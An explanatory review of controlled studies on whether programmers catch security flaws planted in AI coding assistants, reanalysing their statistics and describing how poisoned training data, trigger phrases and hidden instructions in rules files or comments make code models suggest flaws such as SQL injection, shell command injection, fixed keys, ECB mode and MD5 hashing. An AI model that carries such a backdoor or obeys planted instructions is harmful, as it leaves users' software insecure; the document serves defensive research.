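# Do programmers notice flaws planted in AI code suggestions? The evidence from controlled studies

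## What a planted flaw is and how experiments measure whether programmers catch it

AI coding assistants suggest or write program code. A code completion tool suggests the next piece of code from what the programmer has already typed, while a code generation tool writes a whole snippet from a description in plain language. A coding agent edits files and runs commands on its own to carry out a programming task. All of them sometimes produce insecure code that nobody intended. *Insecure by design?* (Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, 2026) explains that their models learn from public code of uneven quality that nobody has selected for security.

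A planted flaw is a security weakness that experimenters or attackers deliberately put into code or into a suggestion. A few experiments have tested what programmers do when an assistant offers them one. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, gave professional developers a poisoned assistant, a coding tool whose model someone has altered to suggest planted flaws on certain requests. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, used a manipulated assistant, a broader term for any tool that experimenters have set up, by any method, to give a chosen insecure answer. Studies of assistants with no planted flaw also help in interpreting the results, as do studies of code review, in which one programmer checks another's changes before they go into a product.

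### How a flaw gets into a suggestion

A language model learns to write code from large collections of existing code, much of it from public repositories. An attacker who adds bad examples to that material can change what the model later suggests, and *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) points out that this requires no access to the model. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, built a scanner for finding poisoned models. Some of these models suggest the flaw only when the request contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger, while others suggest it on any ordinary request about the relevant subject. The model behaves normally on other requests, so a programmer who has used it for weeks without trouble has learned little about how it will respond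 to a request that brings out the flaw. An attacker can also alter a model directly and publish it for others to download.

Hidden instructions act through the text a model reads, without changing the model itself. Besides the programmer's request, an assistant may take in open files, pasted snippets, comments and rules files, which SC Media describes as guiding how a coding agent writes code. Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, reported for the company Pillar Security that attackers could put instructions into rules files using characters that the AI reads but people do not see. In May 2025, the code-hosting site GitHub added a warning about hidden text (GitHub, 2025). Visible instructions also work. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, gave ten openly downloadable models coding tasks with a comment that asked for something insecure.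 Depending on the model, 77.4% to 92.3% of the outputs contained a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on a different set of ordinary tasks. The models were small, and no programmers took part, so the figures show how often the models produced flawed code, not how programmers would respond to it.

### The flaws that experimenters plant

Most of the flaws in these studies are textbook ones. Code with these flaws runs and produces the right output, so testing whether the program works will not find them. Oh and colleagues used the first four below, in tasks where developers had to look up students in a database, find the numerical address of a website and encrypt social security numbers. The examples are in Python.

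SQL is the language in which programs query databases. SQL injection becomes possible when a program glues a user's text into a query:

```python
# insecure
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM students WHERE major = '" + major + "'")
# secure
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM students WHERE major = %s", (major,))
```

With the insecure line, someone can type a quotation mark followed by more SQL to end the intended query early and add their own conditions, for instance to read every student's record. The secure version sends the text separately from the query, so the database treats it as a value to look for, whatever characters it contains.

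Operating-system command injection is the same mistake one level down. Here the program asks the computer to run another program, `nslookup`, which finds a website's address:

```python
# insecure
subprocess.check_output("nslookup " + domain, shell=True)
# secure
subprocess.check_output(["nslookup", domain])
```

The setting `shell=True` passes the whole text to a command interpreter, which gives some punctuation marks a special meaning. If a user enters a web address followed by one of these marks and a second command, the interpreter runs both `nslookup` and the second command. Without the interpreter, `nslookup` receives the user's text as a single argument, so the second command doesn't run.

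Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone who lacks a secret key. A fixed encryption key is one that sits in the program itself:

```python
# insecure
key = b"4f1c09a7e25b8d36"
# secure
key = get_random_bytes(16)
```

The insecure key is the same in every copy of the program, even though it looks random, and anyone who can read the code can read the data. The secure line gets a new key from the operating system's random source. The program then has to keep that key somewhere safe outside the code, and people put this off partly because it is extra work.

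The ECB flaw concerns how a program applies a cipher. AES, the standard cipher, encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes, and a "mode" determines how the blocks fit together:

```python
# insecure
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB)
# secure
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_GCM)
```

ECB mode encrypts each block of data separately with the same key, so identical blocks produce identical encrypted blocks. In a table of encrypted social security numbers, two rows with the same number would show the same encrypted text. An attacker who can get the system to encrypt numbers of their choosing can look for matches in the table. GCM mode mixes in a new value for each message, which removes this pattern, and it also reveals tampering.

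The last flaw is hashing passwords with MD5. A careful site stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. At each login, the site hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash.

```python
# insecure
stored = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
# secure
stored = bcrypt.hashpw(password.encode(), bcrypt.gensalt())
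```

MD5 is a hash function that is weak for storing passwords because it is fast. A thief who steals the stored hashes can guess passwords, hash each guess and look for matches, and modern graphics processors do this extremely fast. Bcrypt is deliberately slow, and a common default setting puts every guess through 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rounds of work. It also adds a salt, a random value that it hashes with the password and that the site stores beside the result. If each of N accounts has a different salt, the thief has to compute N hashes instead of one to test a guess against every account, and two people with the same password have different hashes.

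In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) scored the security of password storage from 0 to 7, with points for features such as hashing, salting, the length of the hash and enough rounds of hashing. An unsalted MD5 hash earns one point. Six points correspond to good industry practice, and the seventh requires a hashing function that also uses a lot of memory. Several later password studies use the same scale.

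### Acceptance, noticing and repair

An experiment with planted flaws can record three outcomes. Acceptance means the planted flaw is still in the code the participant hands in. Noticing means the participant recognises the flaw as a security problem, whether or not they fix it. Repair means the participant replaces the flawed code with secure code. A participant can easily accept a flaw they noticed or repair one they didn't notice, so neither acceptance nor repair is a reliable measure of noticing.

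Imagine five programmers who each need to look up customers by surname. An assistant offers all five the query with the SQL injection flaw.

| Programmer | What happens | Acceptance | Noticing | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | Pastes the query, sees that it works, hands it in | Yes | No | No |
| Jonas | Tests it with the name O'Brien, gets an error from the apostrophe, and switches to the secure form because the error goes away | No | No | Yes |
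| Tomas | Recognises the injection risk, decides that it can wait, hands the query in | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lea | Recognises the risk and rewrites the query | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ines | Dislikes the suggestion's style and writes a query of her own, with a different injection flaw | No | No | No |

All three rates are two in five, although only Lea both noticed the problem and dealt with it, while Jonas was lucky. Ines rejected the planted flaw but still handed in insecure code, which raises the share of insecure programs from two in five to three in five.

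Jonas and Tomas resemble two real developers in the study by Oh and colleagues. One, who had no assistant, wrote a safe database query but said afterwards that its safety was an unintended result of fixing errors. Another tried to replace the fixed key with a random one, but ran into errors, ran short of time, and went back to the tool's suggestion.

Acceptance is the easiest outcome to measure. Researchers look for the suggested fragment in the submitted code; Oh and colleagues kept a separate category for insecure code that did not come from the suggestion. A match is still imperfect evidence of influence, because many people build SQL queries by concatenating strings without any help. Researchers can't measure repair from the final code alone, because a secure submission may come from someone who replaced the planted flaw or from someone who never used the suggestion. They need a screen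 recording or an edit history to distinguish the two.

Noticing is the hardest to measure, because researchers mostly have to ask participants about it, and asking can prompt them to notice. In a pilot for their 2017 study, Naiakshina and colleagues gave participants a survey with questions about secure password storage, and some then went back and added secure storage to their code. In the main study, the researchers allowed this but logged when it happened. People's accounts of what they noticed may also be wrong. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, describe a student who said that security had not occurred to them. The screen recording showed that ChatGPT had recommended bcrypt in the middle of an answer, and that the student had used everything in the answer except that. The student may have skimmed past the recommendation, or read it and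 judged that the task did not call for it, and the recording cannot show which.

### How the design of a study moves the numbers

Most of these experiments hide their purpose behind a cover story. Participants who know that the assistant may be hostile will look for flaws, so they would notice more of them and accept fewer than they would in ordinary work. In the 2017 password study, researchers told half of the students that the topic was the usability of Java frameworks. Researchers explain the real purpose in a debriefing afterwards.

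Even with a cover story, participants may behave differently in a laboratory than they would at work. Nobody will use the code, so they may be careless and accept more suggestions. Two students in the study by Yardim and colleagues said that they would have stored the passwords securely if they had been working for a company. Knowing that someone is recording the screen may instead make participants more careful and less likely to accept suggestions.

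A control group does the same task without the treatment that the experiment is testing. If 80% of people with a poisoned assistant submit insecure code, but 50% of people without it do too, the assistant accounts for only about 30 of those 80 percentage points. Comparing against a group with no AI tool measures the combined effect of having an assistant and having a bad one. To isolate the effect of the planted flaw, the control group needs the same assistant without the poisoning, and few experiments include such a group.

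Another problem is that people in the control group sometimes use AI anyway. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) compared developers who used Google's Gemini with developers who were told not to use AI. They excluded seven people from the no-AI group who admitted in a survey that they had used AI tools. Others may have used them without admitting it, and every undetected case makes the groups look more alike than they should.

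In a between-subjects design, each participant works under only one condition, and the researchers compare groups. Using one assistant therefore can't affect how a participant uses another, but the groups may differ by chance, so the design needs many participants. Jost and colleagues calculated that they needed 159 participants in three groups for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. Much smaller groups are common. If seven of ten participants accept a flaw, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 40% to 89%.

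A within-subjects design puts the same people through every condition, so that each person serves as their own comparison. It needs fewer participants, but the order of events affects the result. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), which studied security advice rather than code, each participant completed five tasks with what seemed to be one chatbot. A normal chatbot answered the first three, and one that gave deliberately bad advice answered the last two. The researchers rotated the order of the topics so that no topic always came last, but the good chatbot always came first. Everyone had therefore received good help on three tasks before the bad advice arrived, which probably made them more likely to accept it. This order is also a fair imitation of a poisoned assistant, which behaves well until it receives a request that triggers bad output. Order can also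 lower acceptance, because a participant who spots one planted flaw may search for the next and reject it for reasons unrelated to the second flaw itself.

Students are cheaper and easier to recruit than professionals, and the evidence on password storage gives little reason to think they accept more flaws. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) gave freelance developers a task similar to the one in the student study. Like the students, the freelancers did not store passwords securely without a prompt. This is good reason to trust student samples on whether prompting matters, but weaker reason to assume that a percentage measured in students applies to a company whose developers know the product and answer for its failures.

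Telling participants to consider security may affect the results more than any other design choice. In the 2017 study, none of the ten students without the instruction stored passwords securely, while four of the ten who had it scored at least six on the seven-point scale. Yardim and colleagues repeated the comparison with freelancers who were allowed to use AI assistants. First submissions averaged 1.3 points without an instruction and 4.0 with an instruction to store the passwords securely. Neither study planted a flaw, but the finding applies fairly directly to studies that do. Researchers who don't mention security to participants measure whether people think of it unprompted, and will tend to find high acceptance of the flaw. Those who ask for secure code, as Jost and colleagues did with all their participants, measure whether people can write it when they try. The same developers could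 therefore produce little insecure code in the second kind of experiment and a lot in the first.

### Expertise, time pressure, trust and visibility

Expertise is one of four factors that recur in explanations of why some people catch a flaw and others do not. It covers both general programming experience, which researchers usually count in years, and knowledge of security in particular. A veteran programmer may know nothing about cipher modes. Self-ratings are an unreliable measure of security knowledge. In the 2017 study, a student who rated their own knowledge of secure password storage at 7 out of 7 stored the passwords as plain text, while a student who gave a rating of 2 followed industry practice. Only the second student had been told to store passwords securely, so the contrast also shows how easily the framing of a task can outweigh a difference in knowledge.

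Time pressure can come from a deadline the experimenters set or from a participant's own wish to finish, and the two are hard to separate. Experimenters can also create pressure by accident. Naiakshina and colleagues advertised one pilot session as lasting four to five hours. Participants who ran over grew frustrated and gave up, and some handed in insecure or broken programs. The researchers discarded the results and advertised eight hours instead.

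In these studies, trust means a willingness to use the tool's suggestions without checking them. Questionnaires record what people say about this, which may differ from what they do. Of the 21 students in the laboratory part of the study by Yardim and colleagues, 14 said that they did not trust security suggestions from AI, yet only two checked every snippet before using it. Glas and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that when code runs and gives the expected result, many developers take that as evidence that it is good enough.

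Visibility is how easily someone looking at the code can see that something is wrong with it. Yan and colleagues describe two ways to produce a web page, both valid and natural in context, but only one protects against malicious input. A casual observer would not see the difference. Visibility depends on the reader as much as on the code. A cryptographer would immediately recognize the letters ECB as a sign of weak encryption, but they mean nothing to most other programmers. Even people who know that keys should not be fixed may miss a fixed key that looks random. When a coding agent changes many files at once, the programmer may never look at the flawed line.

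## Thirty professionals using a poisoned assistant

Oh and colleagues studied how developers deal with poisoned assistants through a laboratory experiment with 30 professionals and an online survey of 238 people, most of them students. They posted the results in 2023 and presented them at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2024. The experiment is more informative than the survey because it recorded what people did with the planted flaws.

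The researchers recruited developers from three companies they had worked with before or had personal connections to. One had more than 30,000 employees, one about 400 and one 60. The developers had an average of ten years of programming experience. C and C++ were their most common languages, just ahead of Python, which the tasks used. Twelve worked mainly in cybersecurity, and the researchers treated them as the security specialists. The other 18 mostly built tools that analyse compiled programs. That work is close to security, so they don't represent, say, the average web developer well.

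Each of the three groups had ten developers, including four specialists. The completion group had a code completion tool, the generation group had a code generation tool that showed its snippets in a pop-up window, and the last group had no AI tool. Both tools ran in the Visual Studio Code editor and used a poisoned version of CodeGen, an openly available model with 6.1 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. No group had an unpoisoned version of the assistant, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the planted flaws.

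Everyone got some starting code and did the encryption, database and website-address tasks in random order. The encryption task had two planted flaws, the fixed key and ECB mode, and the other tasks had one each. The researchers did not reveal that the tools were poisoned or why they were running the study. They asked participants to imagine that they were building a real application, which had to store the social security numbers securely. Only the encryption task therefore came with a hint about security. Each participant gave an interview afterwards and received $12.

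### What the developers handed in

The researchers read each program for weaknesses and tested whether it worked. The table shows how many people in each group handed in code with each weakness. The number in brackets is how many of them got the weakness from the tool's suggestion.

| Weakness | Completion | Generation | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure key | 8 of 10 (4 planted) | 10 of 10 (9 planted) | 4 of 9 |
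| ECB mode | 3 of 10 (3 planted) | 8 of 10 (8 planted) | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 8 of 10 (3 planted) | 9 of 10 (9 planted) | 9 of 10 |
| Command injection | 5 of 10 (3 planted) | 7 of 10 (7 planted) | 2 of 10 |
| All four | 24 of 40 (13 planted) | 34 of 40 (33 planted) | 16 of 38 |

One developer without a tool never got the encryption to work, so two of the cells are out of nine.

Generation users accepted 33 of 40 planted flaws, and completion users accepted 13 of 40. Whether the assistant made their code worse depends on what people would have written without it, and that varied a lot from task to task. On the database task, nine of the ten developers with no tool wrote an injectable query entirely unaided. The generation group did exactly as badly, so its 90% acceptance rate there says very little about the influence of the tool. The only secure query in the no-tool group was the accidental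 one from a developer who was fixing errors. (The paper's text and its table disagree about which developer this was.)

In the website task, by contrast, eight of the ten developers without a tool wrote safe code, but none of them had thought about command injection. They used a Python function that leaves the command interpreter off by default, and they didn't change that setting. The poisoned tools suggested code that switched it on. The encryption task was similar. Four people without a tool found the same web page, whose example used a random key and EAX mode, which, like GCM, reveals tampering. Two more chose EAX and mentioned that the official documentation recommended it.

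The developers without a tool don't seem to have been more careful than the others. They did well where the easiest route happened to be safe and badly where it wasn't, and the planted flaws did most of their damage by replacing a safe default with an unsafe one. In the slides for their conference talk, *ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2024) limit the claim that AI users wrote less secure code to the encryption and website tasks, which is the right reading of the table. Poor results without a planted flaw are also common elsewhere. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professionals worked with and without GitHub Copilot, and nobody wrote a fully secure program either way.

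The table counts every mode except ECB as secure, including CBC and CTR, which conceal the data but do not reveal tampering. The slides show that six of nine developers without a tool chose a mode that does both, compared with three of ten completion users and two of ten generation users.

### Counting people instead of flaws

Oh and colleagues tested the differences with chi-square tests, which compare the counts in a table with those one would expect if the groups did not really differ. The calculation for planted flaws is easy to reproduce. The two tool groups together accepted 46 and avoided 34. If the type of tool made no difference, each group should have accepted about 23 and avoided about 17. In fact the generation group accepted 33 and avoided 7, and the completion group accepted 13 and avoided 27, so every count is off by 10:

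χ² = 10²/23 + 10²/17 + 10²/23 + 10²/17 ≈ 20.5

This matches the value in the paper. The same calculation on the insecure results of all three groups gives 15.5, the other reported value. The reported p-values are both below 0.0005, which would mean that differences this large almost never arise by chance.

The first calculation treats 80 results from 20 people as if they came from 80 people. The chi-square test assumes that each subject contributes to only one cell of the table, according to McHugh's guide to the test in the journal Biochemia Medica. Here each person contributes up to four results, and those results are related. For example, all eleven people who accepted ECB mode from a tool also accepted the fixed key.

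How much this matters depends on how strongly each person's results are correlated. In the extreme case, anyone who accepts one planted flaw accepts them all, so forty results from ten people contain no more information than ten results, and the chi-square values shrink to about a quarter. The 20.5 becomes 5.1 (p ≈ 0.02), and the 15.5 becomes 3.9 (p ≈ 0.14). The first would still be fairly good evidence of a difference, but chance could easily produce the second. The real results were less uniform, so the right p-values are somewhere between these and the published ones.

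A recount by person avoids the problem:

| Planted flaws accepted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion users | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Generation users | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Seven of the ten generation users accepted all four planted flaws, and none of the ten completion users did. If the type of tool made no difference, and seven of these 20 people would have accepted all four flaws with either one, the chance that all seven would end up in the same group is 2 × C(10,7) / C(20,7) = 240 / 77,520, or about 0.003. Four out of four is a somewhat arbitrary cutoff, but generation users also accepted more planted flaws on average, 3.3 compared with 1.3 for completion users. The difference is 2.0, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 3. The main finding therefore holds, although the size of the difference is quite uncertain.

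It is much less clear that the completion tool did any harm overall. Completion users averaged 2.4 weaknesses each, counting their own mistakes as well as the planted flaws, compared with 1.8 for the nine developers who finished every task without a tool. The confidence interval for that difference includes zero, running from about −0.3 to 1.6. Generation users averaged 3.4 weaknesses, and the interval for their difference from the no-tool group runs from about 0.7 to 2.6. There is even less data for single tasks. On command injection, the large gap between seven out of ten and two out of ten has a p-value of about 0.07.

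### Why completion users accepted less

Oh and colleagues attribute the difference to where people got their first draft. A completion tool can suggest little when there is almost no code to complete, so most of its users began by looking for code on the web. The generation tool could write a first draft from a single sentence, so most of its users started with that instead of searching, and their programs contained the flaw from the start.

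Eight completion users took code from web pages, a habit unrelated to security. Five copied and pasted it. The tool made no suggestions for pasted code, so it could not offer the flaw. The other three read the code and typed it in, for instance because the page blocked copying. The tool did make suggestions to them, but they already knew what they wanted to write and often ignored what it offered.

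This explanation is plausible, but the individual results support it only loosely. The five who pasted still accepted 6 of their 20 planted flaws, and the three who typed accepted 3 of 12. The paper doesn't classify the other two, who accepted 4 of 8. The same person may also have pasted code for one task and typed it for another, which would make the comparison less reliable. Copying from the web did not make people's code secure, either. Completion users handed in eleven weaknesses that did not come from the tool, five of them injectable database queries.

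Programmers can also accept a flaw late in a task, while correcting errors. One completion user, a security specialist whom the paper calls C8, had chosen CBC mode for the encryption task when his program gave an error because a piece of code was incomplete. While he was correcting it, the tool suggested ECB, and he accepted, although the mode had not caused the error. He then got an error about the key length and accepted the tool's fixed key as well. He said later that he "wasn't up for figuring out the key length" and had believed the tool would give him a key that fitted.

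C8 was using the tool to make error messages go away, and a suggestion can do that while making the program less secure. The developer who wrote a safe database query by accident was also trying to clear errors, but without a tool, and ended up with better code. Programmers are probably less likely to notice a planted flaw while debugging, because their attention is on a different problem and the suggestion appears to solve it.

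### The generation users who rejected something

Generation users tended to write a short request, such as "Generate AES encryption", and skim the result. They mainly checked its logic and submitted the program if it gave the right output. Four of them were not confident that they understood their own code. All four submitted every planted flaw, and two were security specialists. The generation group still found the tasks easier than the other groups did, and all ten rated the website task "Very easy".

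Only three people in this group rejected or changed any of the suggested flaws. The paper calls them G6, G7 and G10.

G6, who was not a security specialist, did not use the tool on the website task and wrote secure code herself. On an earlier task she had noticed she was turning to the tool before thinking about the problem, and she worried that she would come to see its suggestion as "the only way to go". On the encryption task she used the tool's code and changed the mode from ECB to CCM, which reveals tampering, but she left the fixed key in.

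G7, a specialist with a year of programming experience according to the paper, tried to secure all three tasks and repeatedly asked the tool for safer code. G7 repaired the database query correctly, but tried to make a key by hashing the current time and then went back to the tool's fixed key. The hashed time would also have been a weak key, because an attacker who knows roughly when the program ran can try all the likely times.

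On the website task, G7 added a filter that rejected two special characters. The study scored this as secure, but the program still passed the user's text to the command interpreter, which gives other characters a special meaning too. On a strict count, the planted flaw remained, which raises the generation group's total from 33 to 34 of 40. G7 thought about security more than anyone else in the group but still submitted two planted flaws, or three on the strict count.

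G10, also a specialist, accepted the database query but declined the tool's code on the other two tasks. He was unsure whether the tool was reliable, and said that if he knew such tools worked, he would be "totally okay with using the suggested code". The encryption code he wrote himself used an insecure key.

By the paper's count, these three avoided seven planted flaws between them. Four of the seven were on tasks where the developer didn't use the tool's code, and only G7's two changes were clearly about security. Oh and colleagues infer from these cases that people who understand vulnerabilities and know that tools can suggest insecure code will review suggestions more carefully. That may well be true, and it fits G7, but it doesn't fit G10, who doubted whether the code would work and would presumably have accepted a suggestion from a tool with a good record.

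The interviewers asked participants whether they had noticed the vulnerabilities in the suggested code, but the paper doesn't report how many had. Its percentages therefore measure whether participants accepted the code, not whether they noticed the vulnerabilities.

### What the remarks about haste can show

Most of the security specialists said they had concentrated on making the program work because time was limited. C8 described himself as "so rushed to finish the solution" that he had no time for secure coding, and G7 gave up on a random key partly because of time pressure.

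These remarks fit the idea that time pressure makes people accept more flaws, but the experiment did not test it, because the researchers did not vary how much time participants had. The paper states no time limit, so the pressure may have come from the fixed payment, which gave participants a reason to finish quickly, or from their other work. Participants also gave these explanations when interviewed about security problems in their code, and a shortage of time is an easy excuse.

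The results offer some evidence against haste as the main cause. The generation users found the tasks easiest, so they should have had the most time to check the code, yet they accepted the most planted flaws. Perhaps they finished early instead of using the time they saved. Researchers would need to randomly assign people to short and long sessions to find out whether more time would have helped.

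### Security specialists and years of experience

The counts of accepted flaws for specialists and non-specialists point in opposite directions for the two tools:

| | Completion | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Security specialists | 9 of 16 (56%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Other developers | 4 of 24 (17%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |

Specialists accepted a smaller share of the planted flaws than other developers when using the generation tool, but a much larger share when using the completion tool. Oh and colleagues attribute the second result to the other developers' web searches, since they mostly relied on web pages, some of which had secure examples. In interviews, those who had written secure code knew little about secure coding and said they had cared only about whether the program worked.

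Each cell in this table comes from only four or six people, but the gap in the completion group is larger than one would expect by chance. There are 210 ways to pick four people from the ten completion users, and only four of those groups accepted at least nine flaws in total, as the specialists did. The gap in the generation group could easily be due to chance. These are also only two of many comparisons possible with the same data, and with enough comparisons, some will look striking by chance.

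Specialists also did worse in the group with no tool, where they had nine weaknesses in 16 results and the others had seven in 22. The specialists in this study may therefore just have been less practised at this sort of code, and the completion result needn't mean that expertise makes people more trusting.

The interviews partly support this. Most of the specialists knew about the security problems when the interviewers raised them, and some had guessed that the tasks concerned security. But most were unfamiliar with secure cryptographic practice, and none of the eight who had a tool used a secure key. This suggests that a job in security did not protect these people from these particular flaws, but it is much weaker evidence that security knowledge is useless. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024) reports a similar pattern. Nine of its ten programmers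 accepted at least one disguised planted flaw, including five of the six with security experience.

The paper's analysis of programming experience needs more caution, because some of its percentages do not match its counts. It splits the participants at four years of experience and says that the less experienced seemed to write more secure code. In one place it gives 69% as the share of less experienced developers who used a secure key, although its own count is four of thirteen, or 31%. The counts are as follows:

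| | Under 4 years | 4 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Secure key | 4 of 13 | 3 of 16 |
| Insecure encryption mode | 4 of 13 | 8 of 16 |
| Secure database query | 2 of 13 | 2 of 16 |
| Command injection | 6 of 13 | 7 of 16 |

Even these contain inconsistencies. The last row adds up to 13 people, while the main results show 14. Having 13 people with under four years of experience is also hard to reconcile with an average of ten years and a standard deviation of 5.2. Reporting problems are common in this field. *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (Groß, 2020) found that half of 114 security user studies reported incomplete results.

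Taken at face value, the counts lean slightly towards the less experienced developers on encryption and are about level on the other tasks. The researchers found no significant correlation between years of experience and acceptance on any task. With so few participants, they could have missed anything but a very strong effect, so the result is weak evidence that experience makes no difference. Larger studies without planted flaws give better evidence on this question.

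Participants' confidence was no better a guide to whether their code was secure. They were most confident that they understood their code on the database task, because most of them work with SQL regularly, but 26 of the 30 wrote a query vulnerable to SQL injection.

### What people said about trust

Oh and colleagues ran the online survey before the experiment. They received 270 responses and kept 238 after removing people who failed a simple Python quiz or whose answers seemed insincere. About 90% of the 238 were students, although 83% had programmed for pay at some point.

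A short quiz tested whether participants could spot the kinds of flaws that the researchers later planted in the encryption task. They had to identify the vulnerable lines in two pieces of code, one with a flaw in how it managed a key and one with a flaw in its AES encryption. The key flaw was found by 98 people (41%) and the encryption flaw by 44 (18.5%). Twenty found both, and nearly half found neither. All the quiz participants knew the code contained flaws, but nobody told the developers in the laboratory to expect any.

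Twenty people found both flaws, and about 18 (98 × 44 / 238) would have done so if finding one were unrelated to finding the other. So people who spotted one flaw were hardly more likely than anyone else to spot the other, even though both belong to cryptography. Reported security experience predicted quiz scores only weakly (correlation 0.18). This fits what happened to the specialists in the experiment, and it suggests that studies should measure whether participants know about the particular flaw instead of asking about security experience in general.

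The survey also asked how often people trusted each kind of tool. For completion tools, 51% said always or often and 8% said rarely or never. For generation tools, 12% said often, nobody said always, and 37% said rarely or never. Of the 24 full-time developers in the sample, 18 trusted completion tools always or often, and three trusted generation tools often. Yet in the experiment, generation users accepted about two and a half times as many planted flaws as completion users.

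The survey and the experiment involved different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone acted against their own stated views. But the reasons people gave for distrusting generated code help explain the contrast. Most often, it had bugs or did not do what they had asked for. Only three people mentioned security. Someone who worries about bugs will run the code, but running it doesn't reveal these planted flaws. This kind of distrust is therefore a poor defence against them, and G10 was perhaps lucky to decide against the tool's code on two tasks.

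Some of the trust in completion tools may also have been trust in a different kind of software. Of the 205 people who had used completion tools, 166 named IntelliSense in Visual Studio Code, a menu that largely lists valid names and options by fixed rules. The researchers had explained that they meant tools based on machine learning, but people may still have answered with the familiar menu in mind. Twenty people trusted completion tools because they believed the suggestions came from official documentation, a belief that fits a good menu much better than a language model trained on public code.

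People who reported security experience trusted AI suggestions more than people who did not. The researchers think these participants probably felt able to find and fix any problems. They scored only slightly better on the quiz, which gives little support to that confidence.

These answers date from early in the spread of AI tools. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of developers in its annual survey used AI tools in 2023 and 79% did in 2025. Stated trust has not kept up with use. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, but only 3% trusted it highly. The most common complaint, about solutions that were almost right, is again mainly a worry about whether the code works, so today's more sceptical developers may be no better protected than the people in the 2023 survey.

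In a follow-up email, Oh and colleagues asked survey participants whether they had heard of poisoning attacks and had them explain the idea, to rule out guesses. About 92% of those who replied were unfamiliar with it. The paper doesn't report how many replied, and a similar email about how often people used the tools got only 59 answers. One survey participant came close to the idea without naming it. He distrusted generation tools because they could easily learn from unreviewed answers and so produce faulty code.

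## Warnings and security instructions in password-storage experiments

In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, nobody warned the developers about the tools, and only the encryption task mentioned security. Two later studies examined the effects of giving developers a warning or a security instruction. Both used password storage, a task that many programmers still get wrong even though good practice is well established.

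### Freelancers whose assistant recommended MD5

In a 2025 study by Raphael Serafini, Naiakshina and colleagues, 76 freelance developers did a password storage task in an online lab. In three of the four conditions, the developers had an assistant that resembled ChatGPT and had been manipulated to suggest hashing the passwords with MD5. The researchers tested security prompts, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, and password storage guidelines from OWASP (a non-profit that publishes free security advice) and NIST (the US standards institute).

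According to the paper's abstract, these measures improved people's awareness of security. But 32% of the people notified about insecure AI recommendations still accepted a weak implementation because they thought it was secure, often confidently.

The 32% is a rough figure. If participants were split evenly, each condition had 19 people and the 32% could be six of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 54%. If it is 12 out of 38 instead, the interval is 19% to 47%. The figure also can't show how many people the notices kept from accepting the flaw, because that depends on how many accept the same suggestion without a notice.

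One plausible reason developers used the code despite the warning is that many already thought well of MD5. *Developers Not Immune to Sloppy Password Practices*, a report on an earlier experiment with freelancers, says the researchers attributed insecure code partly to misplaced trust in "standards" such as MD5. That experiment took place before AI assistants were common. A developer who remembers MD5 as a standard and then sees an assistant recommend it may trust those two sources over the warning.

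### Eighty freelancers and two instructions

The 2026 study by Yardim and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the MD5 study, had no planted flaw and let participants use any assistant they liked. The researchers varied two one-sentence instructions in the task description. One asked participants to use an AI tool of their choice, and the other was "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely". Some participants got neither instruction, some got one and some got both.

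The larger part of the study took place online between February and June 2024, with 80 freelancers hired through Upwork. They averaged 6.7 years of experience with Java, the language of the task, and earned $240 each. They had to finish the registration code for a photo-sharing website, including the part that saves the password. The researchers told them the task was part of a study, because earlier work had found that presenting such a task as real company work made no difference to security.

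The researchers scored how securely each submission stored passwords from 0 to 7, where 6 meant good industry practice. Anyone whose first submission stored readable passwords then got a reminder to store them securely and could submit again. The table shows the results before and after these reminders.

| Instruction | Used AI | First average | First score of 6 | Final average | Final score of 6 |
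|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7 of 20 | 1.3 | 4 | 5.2 | 13 |
| Use AI | 15 of 20 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.4 | 7 |
| Store securely | 11 of 20 | 4.0 | 10 | 4.6 | 12 |
| Both | 13 of 20 | 3.3 | 9 | 3.9 | 10 |

Two people never got their programs working, one in each of the first two groups, and the scores leave them out.

Most first scores were either 0 or 6, so few people scored near the average. The researchers therefore used rank-based tests to check whether people in one group tended to score higher than people in another. They also raised the p-values to account for the six comparisons between groups.

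The effect size they report, the rank-biserial correlation, is easy to reproduce from the individual scores. Take the 20 people told only to store passwords securely and the 19 with working programs who were told only to use AI. That makes 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs. The person told about security scored higher in 297 pairs and lower in 12, and the other 71 are ties:

r = (297 − 12) / 380 = 0.75

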